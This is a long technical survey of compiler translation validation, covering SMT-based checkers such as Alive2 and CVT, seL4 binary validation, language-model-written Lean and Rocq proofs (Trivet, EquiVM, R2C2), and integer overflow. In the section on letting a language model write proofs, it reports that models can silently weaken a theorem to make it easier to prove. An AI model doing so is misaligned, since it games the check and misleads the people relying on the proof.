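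The evidence that the tool finds bugs is weaker. Necula ran an older gcc on two programs known to trigger bugs, one in register allocation and one in loop unrolling. For both bugs, the tool reported conditions that it could not prove. Necula claims only one isolated bug in his introduction, perhaps because the alarm for the unrolling bug came with three false alarms in a program of just 100 lines.

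The most important result was probably how little work the validator took to write. It has 10,500 lines of code, about as many as a typical gcc pass. Later validators can compare versions of a program that differ more. According to *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026), a tool called Dynamo compares unoptimised intermediate code directly with optimised machine code, without hints from the compiler.

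### Proving the individual conditions

Once it has a simulation relation, a validator has to prove many small statements about loop-free stretches of code. It usually starts with *symbolic execution*, which runs the code on names instead of numbers. Necula gives an example of two blocks that use different temporary variables and do their additions and multiplications in a different order. When his tool runs them symbolically, both return (5 + i) + (i × 5), which eliminates the differences in naming and order.

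An *SMT solver*, a program that decides logical formulas about data such as integers and bit strings, can then compare the results by searching for an input on which the two expressions differ. If no such input exists, the expressions are equivalent. *No More Translation at Runtime* (2026) uses this method to check short pieces of machine code that a language model has translated from x86-64 for another processor. The correspondence between registers isn't known in advance, so the validator tries the possible pairings and checks each one with a solver called Z3.

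*ESBMC-PLC* (2026) applies the method to ladder diagrams, a graphical language for industrial controllers. It compares its own model of a program with C code that a separate translator generated from the same file. Each query covers one *scan*, a single pass through the controller's loop, and starts both sides with the same inputs and the same arbitrary stored values. If the solver finds no difference, the two sides agree after one scan from any of these starting states. Some of the states may never occur in a real run, so a reported difference is not always a bug. The tool also repeats each query with one compared value deliberately flipped. If this second query finds no difference, the comparison itself is faulty.

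Solvers find multiplication and other arithmetic difficult, but a validator can often avoid it. Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel (1998), in *The Code Validation Tool (CVT)*, replace most operations with *uninterpreted functions*. An uninterpreted function is a symbol about which the prover knows only one fact, that equal inputs give equal outputs. In their example, the source computes

z = (x1 + y1) × (x2 + y2)

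and the compiler splits this into u1 = x1 + y1, u2 = x2 + y2 and z = u1 × u2. The validator replaces + with F and × with G. It then has to prove that, if u1 = F(x1, y1), u2 = F(x2, y2) and z = G(u1, u2), then z = G(F(x1, y1), F(x2, y2)). The two uses of G have equal inputs, so their outputs are equal and the proof is complete. It would hold for any two operations, and therefore holds for addition and multiplication.

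The simplification can cause false alarms but not false acceptances. If the compiler rewrites a < b as b > a, a prover that treats < and > as unrelated symbols can't prove them equivalent. CVT therefore first interprets only equality and basic logic, and if the proof fails, it tries again with the usual meaning of the comparison operators. Even that would not be enough for Necula's fifth row, which depends on multiplying out g × (i + 1).

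CVT next replaces each function result with a new variable. The example formula then has 11 variables and depends only on which of them are equal, so it is enough to let each one range from 1 to 11. That still leaves 11^11 combinations, or about 285 billion. CVT reduces this to 16 by analysing which variables the formula compares.

For large programs, CVT also splits the formula stating that the C code refines its source. This formula typically consists of hundreds of smaller conditions joined by "and", so the tool can prove each one separately. For each condition, it keeps only the assumptions that the condition depends on, directly or through other variables. Splitting creates more proofs, but each is much shorter, which helps because the time for a proof can grow exponentially with its size.

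In the SACRES turbine study, SNECMA divided the program by hand into five modules, which CVT checked as follows.

| Module | Time for finished proofs | Conditions | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 min 54 s | 530 | 0 |
| M2 | 1 min 30 s | 533 | 0 |
| M3 | 27 s | 124 | 0 |
| M4 | 2 min 22 s | 308 | 0 |
| M5 | 3 min 31 s | 860 | 3 |
| Total | 9 min 44 s | 2,355 | 3 |

A module is correct only if all its conditions hold, so the three unfinished ones left M5 undecided. They depended on most of the module's assumptions, and each contained more than 50 uses of some operators. The tool must add a constraint for every pair of uses of the same operator, so 50 uses require 1,225 constraints. The follow-up paper reports times of 5 minutes 55 seconds for M5 and 12 minutes 8 seconds for the whole program, and lists no unfinished conditions.

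Ngo, Talpin and colleagues later adapted the 1998 approach to a 20-year-old code generation suite with 500,000 lines of C (*Modular Translation Validation of a Full-sized Synchronous Compiler using Off-the-shelf Verification Tools*). They used an existing SMT solver, Yices, instead of writing their own prover.

### Why a validator may refuse a correct program

No validator can decide correctly for every pair of programs. For any program P that prints nothing, we can write a program Q that runs P and then prints 1. Q is equivalent to a silent infinite loop exactly when P never stops. A validator that was always right could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

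The proof assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a validator could in principle follow the two programs through every combination of states and inputs until no new combinations appeared. In practice there are far too many to check. A single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible contents, a number with 2,467 digits.

Compiler output is easier to check against its source than an arbitrary pair of programs because compilers also rely on mechanical reasoning. If a compiler can show by a fixed procedure that a change is safe, an equally powerful validator should usually be able to confirm it. *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model* uses this observation to simplify its treatment of memory, which only needs to be as precise as LLVM's own analyses.

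A validator that has rules for all of its compiler's techniques may therefore rarely reject a correct output. *Latency-Preserving Rewrites and Translation Validation for Dynamic Quantum Circuits* (2026) describes a checker for an optimiser of quantum programs. The checker would reject even a correct output if its rules couldn't match it to the source, but it accepted all 976 jobs from 66 benchmark programs. Necula's task was much harder because he had to infer gcc's changes from outside the compiler.

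### What to do after a refusal

If the validator returns a counterexample, developers can run both programs on it. If the target does something the source doesn't allow, the compiler has a bug and nobody should use the output. If the programs agree, the counterexample probably comes from a simplification in the validator, such as an uninterpreted function or a starting state that never occurs. The validator can then try again with a more precise model, as CVT does.

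The generator could also give the validator hints. Necula suggests that compilers should mark how each branch in the target relates to the source, which would make his guesses unnecessary. A compiler could also supply the whole simulation relation, or the combined program that CoVaC would otherwise have to construct. The validator doesn't have to trust any of this information, because it checks a relation from the compiler the same way as one it found itself. A wrong hint leads at worst to another refusal.

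If help isn't available, the compiler can keep the version from before the rejected optimisation, as Axon does. This is safe only if the earlier version has passed its own check or comes from a verified stage. The loss is often small, because if the validator checks one function at a time, the compiler has to revert only the functions that fail. If an optimisation causes false alarms in 10 per cent of functions, the compiler can leave those unoptimised and still optimise the other 90 per cent.

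The last option is to recompile with different settings or another compiler. Lower optimisation levels often help, as they did with gcc's code for seL4. Recompiling until something passes is harmless if the validator never accepts an incorrect translation, but if it sometimes does, each attempt adds another chance of error. If a validator wrongly accepts one in a thousand incorrect translations, it has about a 63 per cent chance of accepting at least one of a thousand different incorrect versions.

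## Choosing the level of code at which to check, and the tool

A validator checks only the part of compilation between the two programs it compares. In a modern compiler, the *front end* turns the source into an *intermediate representation* (IR), a language between source code and machine code. Optimisation passes rewrite the IR, and the *back end* turns the result into machine instructions. An assembler and a linker then combine these instructions with other code into a binary. A check that starts after the front end or stops before the linker can't detect mistakes in the stages it leaves out.

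A check between passes compares two versions of the IR. These are usually similar, so the proofs are short. A failure also points to a particular pass, but the front end and back end remain unchecked. A check from IR to machine code covers the back end too, but has to relate two quite different languages. A check from source to binary covers the whole compiler, and its result applies directly to the file that runs. It is the most difficult check because the two programs differ by every change the compiler made.

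Separate checks can be combined, because if B refines A and C refines B, then C refines A. But this works only if both checks are based on the same semantics for B. Suppose integer overflow in B wraps around in the first check but is undefined in the second, so that C may do anything when B overflows. Both checks may pass even though C does something that A never allowed.

### Checking optimisation passes with Alive2

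Alive2, the validator that Lopes and colleagues built for LLVM, compares a function's IR before and after an optimisation. It requires no changes to LLVM, whose 2.6 million lines of C++ they consider impractical to verify. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, state the refinement condition as three rules, which must hold for every input:

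- If the source has immediate undefined behaviour, such as a division by zero, the target may do anything.
- If the source returns poison, the target may return anything, but must not have immediate undefined behaviour.
- If the source returns an ordinary value, the target must return the same value, again without immediate undefined behaviour.

Alive2 turns each function into formulas that describe its effect on an arbitrary input. For each register, one formula gives the value as a string of bits and another is true if the value is poison. A further formula is true if the run has had immediate undefined behaviour. Let v, p and u be the source's return value, its poison formula and its undefined-behaviour formula, and let v′, p′ and u′ be the same for the target. Leaving aside memory and a few complications, refinement fails on an input when

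not u, and (u′ or (not p and (p′ or v′ ≠ v)))

Any input that makes this true is a counterexample. If the SMT solver proves that none exists, the optimisation is correct for this function. In the earlier example where LLVM replaced two tests with a single test of x & y, the solver would find the input where x is false and y is poison. On that input, the source is well defined, so u is false, but the target branches on poison, so u′ is true.

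LLVM's *undef* value complicates checking because it can be different each time the program reads it. If a is undef, a + a may be odd, because the two reads may give different numbers, whereas 2 × a is always even. A compiler may therefore replace a + a with 2 × a, but not the reverse. Alive2 uses a new variable for each read, and the solver must check that the source could have produced every result the target can produce. To keep this manageable, Alive2 treats each argument as either fully undefined or fully defined, so it may miss a bug that involves only a few undefined bits. This matters less now that LLVM has deprecated undef.

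Memory is another difficulty. *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model* explains that a verifier with no other information must assume that a load or store could access any object in memory, so the solver must consider each one as a separate case. Once Alive2 had a suitable encoding, it found 21 new bugs in LLVM's memory optimisations.

Alive2 handles loops by *bounded* validation. It replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, so the formulas describe only runs that finish within that many iterations. Suppose an optimisation makes a loop process eight array elements at a time, and the new code goes wrong only when elements are left over after at least one full group of eight. The shortest array that exposes the bug has nine elements. With a bound of eight iterations, Alive2 accepts the faulty code because it never checks a run that reaches a ninth element. Raising the bound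 makes the formulas longer and eventually too hard to solve.

Lopes and colleagues chose to avoid false alarms, even though this meant missing some bugs. This is reasonable for a tool that helps developers find bugs, since developers would soon ignore a tool that kept reporting bugs in correct code. It is a worse choice for a tool that decides whether a program may run, because accepting a faulty program is then more harmful than rejecting a correct one.

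### What Alive2 found, and when it runs out of time

Lopes and colleagues started running Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests in the summer of 2019. By 2021 they had reported 47 new bugs, of which 28 had been fixed. Some were ordinary programming mistakes, but others came from disagreements about what the IR means. For example, LLVM's *select* instruction chooses between two values, and its specification was vague about how it handles poison. At least five interpretations were possible, and several of them were in use in different parts of LLVM. Each part could be correct under its own interpretation, but together they miscompiled real programs. The LLVM developers had to agree on a meaning before anyone could correct the code. In all, Alive2 led to eight changes to the specification.

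Liao and colleagues tested how often Alive2 times out, using 30 correct optimisations on fixed-size integers. They picked 15 that Alive2 could prove within its standard limit of 10 seconds, and 15 that were hard for solvers. Alive2 proved each easy one in under a second, but only five of the hard ones within two hours. It therefore timed out on a third of the set, though the rate in ordinary use should be lower because they chose half the cases for difficulty. It also found counterexamples for 29 of 30 incorrect optimisations. More time doesn't seem to help much. In the original Alive2 study, raising the limit from one minute to five produced less than 5 per cent more results.

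The solver can fail to prove even a simple statement. If / is division that discards the remainder, (x / y) × y is never greater than x. Alive2 could not prove this for 32-bit numbers in two hours. The solver converts each operation into a circuit of logic gates, a method called *bit-blasting*, and the algebra that makes the statement obvious to a person is hard to recover from the circuits.

In 2026 LLVM developers still use Alive2 to check proposed optimisations before accepting them. Its main limits are still that it checks loops only up to a bound and needs a separate check for each integer size. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* mentions two related tools that get help from the compiler. DESTIVA makes LLVM mark the instructions that each pass changes, so that Alive2 can check only those parts. This is faster, but it works only on functions without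 loops, and a wrong mark could lead it to accept an incorrect change. Crellvm makes two LLVM passes produce a proof with each output, and it found four bugs.

### From intermediate code to machine code

IR can use any number of typed registers, while machine code has a small fixed set and treats memory as plain bytes. A validator for the back end therefore has to work out where the compiler put each IR value. Dynamo, which needs no hints from the compiler, does this when comparing unoptimised IR from Clang (LLVM's C front end) with optimised x86 assembly from Clang, gcc or Intel's compiler. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* reports that Dynamo validated 64 of the 72 procedures in the compression program bzip2 at -O1 (89 per cent) and 54 at -O2 (75 per cent). The work took about six hours of processor time, although every procedure had fewer than 190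 instructions.

Dynamo does not check Clang's front end, the assembler or the linker. Clang's front end is less of a risk when gcc produces the assembly code, because gcc has its own C front end. If Clang mistranslated the source, its output would probably not match gcc's, and Dynamo would raise an alarm. The same mistake could appear on both sides of the comparison if Clang produced both.

An earlier validator by Rival compared C source with PowerPC assembly from gcc, and used gcc's debugging information to match variables and program points between the two. It took less than ten seconds on three embedded programs of up to 74,000 lines, with no false alarms, but these programs had no dynamic memory allocation and little optimisation. For optimised code, the debugging information was partly wrong and had to be repaired by hand. Such hints from the compiler can save a lot of searching, but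 they may be inaccurate unless the compiler's developers have a reason to maintain them.

### From C source to the seL4 binary

The developers of the seL4 kernel had proved that its C code meets its specification, but a compiler bug could still have made the binary behave differently. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) closed most of this gap for binaries compiled with an unmodified gcc 4.5.1.

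Their method first translates the machine code into logic. A detailed model of the ARM processor provides a theorem about the effect of each instruction, and a decompiler combines these theorems. For example, suppose one instruction doubles register r0 and the next adds 1 to it. If r0 starts as x, the first theorem gives r0 = x + x, and combining it with the second gives r0 = x + x + 1. The decompiler therefore outputs f(x) = x + x + 1, in 32-bit arithmetic. It also outputs a proof that the two instructions compute this function, so nobody has to trust the decompiler itself.

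The validator then converts the lifted function and the C function into a common graph language. It uses heuristics to find where to match each loop, and SMT solvers to prove that the machine code refines the C. Murray and Sewell (2013) point out that combining this result with the earlier proofs gives security theorems about the binary itself, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

At -O1 the validator accepted every function except three with nested loops. At -O2 it accepted 145 of 225, or 64 per cent. Hasp Project's slides, quoted earlier, gave about 55 per cent. The two percentages may count different sets of functions, since 145 is 55 per cent of about 264. A team that needs a complete check would have to accept the slower code from -O1 and find another solution for the nested loops.

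Sewell and colleagues used an unmodified gcc, but they had to change some of the kernel's type definitions to remove unused space in data structures, and to rewrite two functions. Their check left out the routines written in assembly language and the volatile accesses, which are reads and writes that control hardware. A check from source to binary can therefore still leave parts of the binary unchecked.

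The solvers were another concern because nothing checked their answers. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes work towards repeating the proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks each step of a formal proof. The concern is justified, since one of Dynamo's solvers returned a wrong answer during the experiments. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness*, Matthew Brecknell, Zoltan A. Kocsis and others later extended the seL4 method from ARM to 64-bit RISC-V processors.

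### Letting a language model write the proof

Proof assistants can handle the loops and multiplications that SMT solvers cannot, but someone has to write the proofs, and for a long time this took too much work to repeat for every compiler output. Language models have made it much easier. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote a 7,800-line compiler proof in about four days. The author had spent several months on a comparable proof.

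Language models make many mistakes in proofs, but these don't affect soundness, because a small program in the proof assistant, the *kernel*, checks the finished proof. The kernel does the same job as the proof checker in Pnueli and colleagues' original design. If the kernel is correct, a bad prover can waste time and money but can't make the validator accept a false theorem.

The kernel doesn't know whether the theorem is the one that somebody wanted. Models can silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, as *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns. The statement therefore has to be out of the model's control. In Liao and colleagues' tool, Trivet, an ordinary program generates the theorem from the source and target. The tool then accepts a proof only if it meets four conditions:

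1. The kernel accepts it.
2. It contains no placeholders, which the proof language Lean provides for unfinished steps.
3. It uses no axioms beyond the standard ones.
4. The theorem and the definitions of the source and target are unchanged.

### Trivet: optimisations of any integer size

Trivet checks the same kind of LLVM optimisation as Alive2. It first divides the proof into cases according to where undefined behaviour or poison could occur. Trivet proves many of these cases itself, because the source's behaviour is undefined and the target may do anything. It leaves the others as gaps for the model to fill. At the same time, the model searches for a counterexample, and Trivet turns any correct one into a proof that refinement fails.

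Liao and colleagues tried Trivet with the model GPT-5.5 on 148 optimisations, half of them correct. Trivet refuted 73 of the 74 incorrect ones and proved all 74 correct ones, including the 30 correct fixed-size optimisations from the Alive2 test. Other proofs covered every permitted integer size at once, which Alive2 cannot do.

Dividing the proof into cases saved a lot of work. When the model had to write complete proofs, it proved only 47 of the 60 correct loop-free optimisations, at an average of $13.23 per proof, compared with $1.47 for the same 47 with the cases prepared. Trivet is still much slower than Alive2 on easy problems, with a median of 463 seconds where Alive2 took less than one, so it makes sense to run Alive2 first and use Trivet when Alive2 times out.

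Trivet can prove some loops correct for any number of iterations. In one example, the source divides n by a, then divides the result by b by repeatedly subtracting b. The target computes n / (a × b) directly. If n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the source starts with x = 33 and subtracts 4 eight times, while the target divides 100 by 12. Both return 8. To prove this in general, the model found the invariant

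q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a × b)⌋

where q counts the subtractions so far and the brackets mean rounding down. Each subtraction adds 1 to q and takes 1 from ⌊x / b⌋, so the total stays the same. When the loop stops, x is less than b, so the second term is zero and q equals the target's answer.

So far, however, the source can contain only one simple loop, and the target can contain none. Trivet also doesn't support memory or floating-point numbers, and it was tested on individual optimisations, not whole programs. The one incorrect optimisation it failed to refute computes x × n instead of using a loop to add x to a total n times. When n is zero and x is poison, the loop returns 0 because it never uses x, but the multiplication returns poison. None of the model's five attempts found this case.

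### EquiVM: the bytecode of smart contracts

EquiVM applies the same approach to finished programs. It checks *smart contracts*, programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, as *bytecode* for a simple stack-based machine. Several features of this machine make checking easier. Contracts can't exceed 24 kilobytes. Their bytecode can't change after deployment, so one proof lasts for the life of the contract. Every instruction also uses some of a prepaid fee called *gas*, so no run can continue forever.

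EquiVM compares the bytecode with a specification written in Stele, a language that resembles the common contract language Solidity. A translator drafts the specification from the source, and an agent completes it and compares its behaviour with the bytecode on random inputs. The agent then proves in Lean that every execution of the bytecode either runs out of gas or matches an execution of the specification. As in the seL4 work, the proof combines theorems about individual instructions. Anyone relying on the result doesn't have to trust the compiler but should read the specification, because no proof connects it to the source. The comparison leaves out gas use, event logs and the data in error messages.

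*Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* reports that agents proved all 35 contracts they were given, totaling 11,146 lines of source. GPT-6 Astra took 6 to 35 hours for each of the nine main test contracts, and four of these proofs required only the initial prompt. The longest proof has almost 200,000 lines, and Lean took 4 to 46 minutes to check each of the nine. In two contracts, the work also exposed a known compiler bug that the random tests had missed. Under rare conditions, the bytecode failed to erase old data. The researchers switched to a corrected compiler before proving these contracts.

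Four of the nine theorems include extra conditions. For example, the Comet theorem applies only below a certain amount of gas. With more gas than any block could supply, the bytecode would fail where the specification succeeds. The agent reported this problem, and the researchers narrowed the theorem. The condition is acceptable because the runs it excludes can't happen in practice, but a person has to read the condition to judge that.

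The original proof for the contract of Safe, a digital wallet, took 18 hours. Repairing it after each of four source changes took between 39 minutes and 1 hour 41 minutes. Repairing it after a change of optimiser setting took 28 minutes, although almost every address in the bytecode had moved. Repairing it after a switch to the compiler's other code-generation pipeline took 11 hours, so the work seems to depend on how much the structure of the code changes, not on whether the source changes.

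### Translating C into Rust

A language model can also be the generator. Many teams want to translate C programs into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and models often restructure the code as they translate. No general proof about such a generator is available, so checking each output is the only way to get a guarantee for all of the program's inputs. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) describes R2C2, a tool for checking these translations.

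Existing formal definitions of C and Rust describe behaviour in different terms, so R2C2 compiles both programs to LLVM IR and compares the results. The two programs can still represent the same data differently. For example, a C array is a pointer to its first element, while the usual Rust equivalent is a structure containing a pointer, a length and a capacity. R2C2 relates both to the same abstract list. An agent then proves, in the proof assistant Rocq, that the Rust version refines the C version for runs of any length.

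Kim and colleagues tested R2C2 on 519 translations of small C programs, which averaged 13 lines. R2C2 proved 486 of them (94 per cent) correct and failed on seven that used unsupported features. The average check took 23 minutes and cost $2.91, but a program with three nested loops took more than five and a half hours and cost $44. On seven hard programs, the model with the lowest price per token cost more on average than the next cheapest, $40.77 compared with $27.29, and failed to finish one of them.

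R2C2 produced counterexamples for the other 26 translations, but only three showed real differences. In one, the C program stores a string's length in a 32-bit integer. If the string has 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length is 3, so the program stops after three characters. The Rust version continues through the string and crashes when it reaches the end of a small array. The other two differ only when the computer runs out of memory, and Kim and colleagues accept that many people would consider those translations correct.

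The 23 false alarms came from the choice of level. In one program, the C code adds 1 to the largest integer, which is undefined behaviour, so any Rust translation would be acceptable. But Clang's IR uses an ordinary addition that wraps around, which gives the C program a definite result that the Rust program doesn't match. R2C2 could also accept an incorrect Rust translation if Clang compiled the C program incorrectly and the translation matched that incorrect version.

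Two earlier tools did much worse on the same translations. VERT, which tests random inputs and then checks up to 14 iterations of each loop, validated 158. RustAssure, which explores a limited number of paths through each program, validated 147. Neither tool's checks cover every possible run of a program. VERT also reported false counterexamples for 120 translations that R2C2 had proved correct. In 65 cases it had used invalid inputs, such as an array with the wrong length. In 32 it had required identical outputs instead of refinement, and in the other 23 it had changed the program while preparing it. Neither tool found a valid counterexample for the three real differences.

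R2C2 has also handled a larger program, a 312-line image compression library. Its two main functions took 12.6 and 7 hours. Because the method takes this long on so little code, it currently suits programs that are small, valuable or unlikely to change.

### The tools compared

The best level depends on what people already trust. Compiler developers benefit most from checks between passes, which are quick and show which pass is wrong. A team that has proved its source code correct needs a check that reaches the binary, since otherwise the proof may not apply to the program that runs. The percentages below come from different sets of programs, so they can't be used to rank the tools.

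| Tool | What it compares | Loops | Share validated | What must be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive2 | LLVM IR before and after optimisation | Up to a fixed bound | 20 of 30 correct optimisations (67%), half chosen as hard | Model of LLVM IR, encoding, SMT solver |
| Trivet | LLVM IR before and after optimisation | One simple loop replaced by loop-free code, any number of iterations | 74 of 74 correct optimisations | Model of LLVM IR, Lean kernel |
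| R2C2 | LLVM IR from C and from Rust | Any number of iterations, including nested loops | 486 of 519 translations (94%) | Model of LLVM IR, models of library functions, Rocq kernel; front ends of both compilers for claims about the source |
| Dynamo | Unoptimised LLVM IR and x86 assembly | Yes | 64 of 72 procedures at -O1 (89%), 54 at -O2 (75%) | Models of both languages, the tool, SMT solvers |
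| seL4 validator | C source and ARM binary | Yes, but not the nested loops at -O1 | All but three functions at -O1, 145 of 225 at -O2 (64%) | Models of C and ARM, proof rules, SMT solvers |
| EquiVM | Stele specification and Ethereum bytecode | Any number of iterations, including nested loops | 35 of 35 contracts | Model of the Ethereum machine, Lean kernel and compiler, specification |

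## When the source has unlimited integers and memory and the machine does not

Processors store an integer in a *word* with a fixed number of bits, usually 32 or 64. A 32-bit word has 2³² possible values, which range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647 for a *signed* integer and from 0 to 4,294,967,295 for an *unsigned* one. A calculation *overflows* when its result falls outside the range for its type. The processor then normally keeps only the lowest 32 bits, so the result *wraps around* and is wrong by a multiple of 2³².

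Python's integers have no size limit, so they never overflow. In C, unsigned integers wrap around when they overflow, while signed overflow is undefined behaviour. Greenaway, Lim and colleagues (2014) explain in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* that gcc 4.7 uses the signed rule to simplify s + 1 > s to true when s is signed. The same simplification would be a bug for an unsigned u, because u + 1 is 0 when u has its largest value. Even "if u × 2 = 4, then u = 2" fails for 32-bit unsigned integers, since 2³¹ + 2 also doubles to 4.

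Division and shifts can differ even when the numbers are small. C rounds −7 / 2 towards zero, to −3, while Python's whole-number division rounds down, to −4. Shifting −7 right by one place also typically gives −4, so a C compiler can't replace a signed division by 2 with a shift alone. With unlimited integers, shifting 1 left by 32 places gives 4,294,967,296. But for a 32-bit word, an x86 processor uses only the last five bits of the shift count, which are all zero here, so it returns 1.

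Exponentiation caused a similar error in *ForTress*, the system for translating Fortran into Python. Fortran evaluates 2 to the power −1 as 0 if both numbers are integers, whereas Python gives 0.5. An early translation rule used Python's operator, and Lean confirmed a counterexample. The repaired rule calls a helper function that follows Fortran's definition, and a proof covers every integer exponent. When Claude Opus 5.5 translated the same code without these rules, it kept the faulty version.

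### The midpoint of two large numbers

A program that searches a sorted array often needs the midpoint of two positions, (l + r) / 2. If l is 2,000,000,000 and r is 2,100,000,000, a source with unlimited integers computes a sum of 4,100,000,000 and returns 2,050,000,000. That midpoint fits in a 32-bit signed word, but the sum does not. A target that uses such words therefore wraps the sum around to 4,100,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −194,967,296 and halves it to get −97,483,648.

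A validator that reasons over ideal integers accepts this target because symbolic execution of both programs returns the same expression, (l + r) / 2. Uninterpreted functions don't help either. Replacing + with the same symbol F on both sides is safe only if both sides use the same operation, and here only one addition wraps around. The validator would need two different symbols, and then it couldn't prove anything without further facts about l and r. Similarly, ForTress models the integers of both languages as mathematical integers, so its proofs don't cover Fortran integer overflow.

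A validator that works on bit strings rejects the target. It represents l and r as 32-bit strings and computes the target's sum in 32 bits and the source's in 33, which is enough for the sum of any two 32-bit signed integers. It then queries an SMT solver for values of l and r that make the two results differ, such as 2,000,000,000 and 2,100,000,000.

The machine code that is wrong for a source with unlimited integers is a correct translation of a C program that computes the same expression, (l + r) / 2, with signed integers. Signed overflow is undefined behaviour in C, so when l + r overflows, the target may return anything, including −97,483,648.

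For the source with unlimited integers, the validator can still prove the weaker statement that both programs return the same number if −2³¹ ≤ l + r ≤ 2³¹ − 1. This *side condition* becomes part of the theorem, and the code that calls the function has to satisfy it. For example, it holds whenever l and r are positions in an array with at most 2³⁰ elements. Somebody should check that the condition is reasonable, because a condition that no input satisfies would let any target pass.

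### Why MUX cannot underflow

In MUX, the program that counts down from each input, only the subtraction N = ZN − 1 could leave the machine's integer range, and it never does. Pnueli and colleagues' proof that the C translation is correct does not show this, because it assumes ideal integers. ZN can be as low as −2,147,483,648, the bottom of the range, because the program accepts negative inputs. But the C code subtracts only when h2 is false, and by the invariant ZN is then greater than 1, so the result is at least 1.

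To turn this into a proof, the validator can strengthen the invariant to require that N and ZN stay within the 32-bit range and equal the numbers the source would compute. This is true of ZN at the start, when it is 1. Copying a value preserves this property, and the guard ensures that the subtraction does too. Reading an input preserves it only if the input fits. Signal's integers include 3,000,000,000, which a 32-bit signed integer can't hold, so the theorem needs a side condition on the inputs.

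Now suppose that both programs add 1 instead of subtracting it. After an input of 3, the source outputs 3, 4, 5 and so on, and never reads another input because ZN stays above 1. The C code does the same for 2,147,483,645 outputs, up to 2,147,483,647. The source's next output is 2,147,483,648, but the C code typically wraps around to −2,147,483,648. In the iteration after that, ZN is below 1 in the C code, so it reads another input, unlike the source.

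At a thousand iterations a second, this failure takes about 25 days to appear, so ordinary tests would probably miss it. A proof over ideal integers would miss it too, since the proof works with either + or −. A bit-string check finds it in one step. The guard still implies ZN > 1 but gives no upper limit, so the solver can set ZN = 2,147,483,647 and break the invariant.

### Repairs and their costs

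The repair with the least run-time overhead is to prove a range for every intermediate value, which adds no instructions but may require a different formula. If 0 ≤ l ≤ r, the target can compute l + (r − l) / 2, in which no step gives a result above r. In the example, r − l is 100,000,000, half of that is 50,000,000, and the answer is 2,050,000,000. But if l is −2,000,000,000 and r is 2,000,000,000, the difference overflows, although the original sum would have been 0. The new formula therefore still requires proof of a side condition, such as 0 ≤ l ≤ r.

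If nobody can prove the range, the target can check it at run time and stop before an overflow. For a non-negative l, it stops if r > 2,147,483,647 − l. This adds a few instructions to each calculation and weakens the guarantee, because the target may stop where the source would have given an answer. In C, the check must come before the addition, because a later check can't prevent the overflow and the compiler may delete it for the same reason that gcc simplifies s + 1 > s.

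A third option is to use multi-word integers, which spread a large number over as many words as it needs. They give the right answer as long as there is enough memory, but they are slower, and the validator has to relate a list of words to the single number it represents. A full multi-word library is often unnecessary. Computing the midpoint, for example, needs only a 64-bit register for the sum.

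Finally, the developers can define the source in terms of machine words. If the source arithmetic also wraps around, −97,483,648 is the correct result, and the validator doesn't have to prove that values stay in range. The extra work falls to whoever has to show that the source does something useful. *HACL\**, a verified cryptographic library, takes this approach. According to *Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* (2021), its programmers choose the word sizes themselves when they turn a mathematical specification into an implementation, and then have to prove that the implementation meets the specification.

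### Fiat Cryptography: inferring the ranges

Range proofs are easiest to automate for code without loops. *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2019) describes Fiat Cryptography, which generates such code in C from general algorithms. Cryptographic calculations use integers of several hundred bits, so a program has to split each one into smaller digits, called *limbs*. For arithmetic modulo 2^255 − 19, which the widely used Curve25519 requires, a common choice on 64-bit processors is five limbs of 51 bits. The 13 spare bits in each word leave room for sums to grow before the program has to carry to the next limb.

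Erbsen and colleagues first prove each algorithm correct over unlimited integers. The addition algorithm, for example, adds the two numbers' limbs in pairs, and a short induction shows that the resulting list represents the correct sum. This proof would fail for 64-bit limbs because repeated additions would eventually overflow. The generator then fixes the number of limbs and unrolls the algorithm into a sequence of simple assignments before choosing the word sizes.

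To do so, it needs the range of each input. It goes through the assignments in order, calculates the smallest and largest possible values of each result, and picks the smallest word that can hold them all. In one example with three limbs, a₁, a₂, a₃ and b₁ lie between 0 and 2³¹, while b₂ and b₃ lie between 0 and 2³⁰.

| Assignment | Range | Word size |
|---|---|---|
| n₁ = a₁ + b₁ | 0 to 2³² | 64 bits |
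| n₂ = a₂ + b₂ | 0 to 2³¹ + 2³⁰ | 32 bits |
| n₃ = a₃ + b₃ | 0 to 2³¹ + 2³⁰ | 32 bits |

The first result needs a 64-bit word because 2³² is one more than the largest 32-bit unsigned value. The analysis has a correctness proof, so nobody needs to check these ranges by hand.

The range analysis can produce false alarms because it does not track how variables are related. Karatsuba multiplication, which replaces some slow multiplications with additions, uses the expression (a + b)(c + d) − ac. Suppose all four variables lie between 0 and 10. The product then lies between 0 and 400, and ac between 0 and 100, so the analysis gives the difference a lower bound of −100. But the expression equals ad + bc + bd, which lies between 0 and 300. Fiat Cryptography lets the programmer supply this expanded form for the range analysis while the generated code uses the original. The proof assistant Coq then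 checks automatically that the two are equal.

Experts often get such ranges wrong. In slides about the project, Erbsen and colleagues quote a message about how OpenSSL, a popular cryptographic library, implemented P-256, another standard system. Several "doesn't overflow" comments in the code were incorrect. The first fix was also wrong, and the next made the code slightly slower on some processors.

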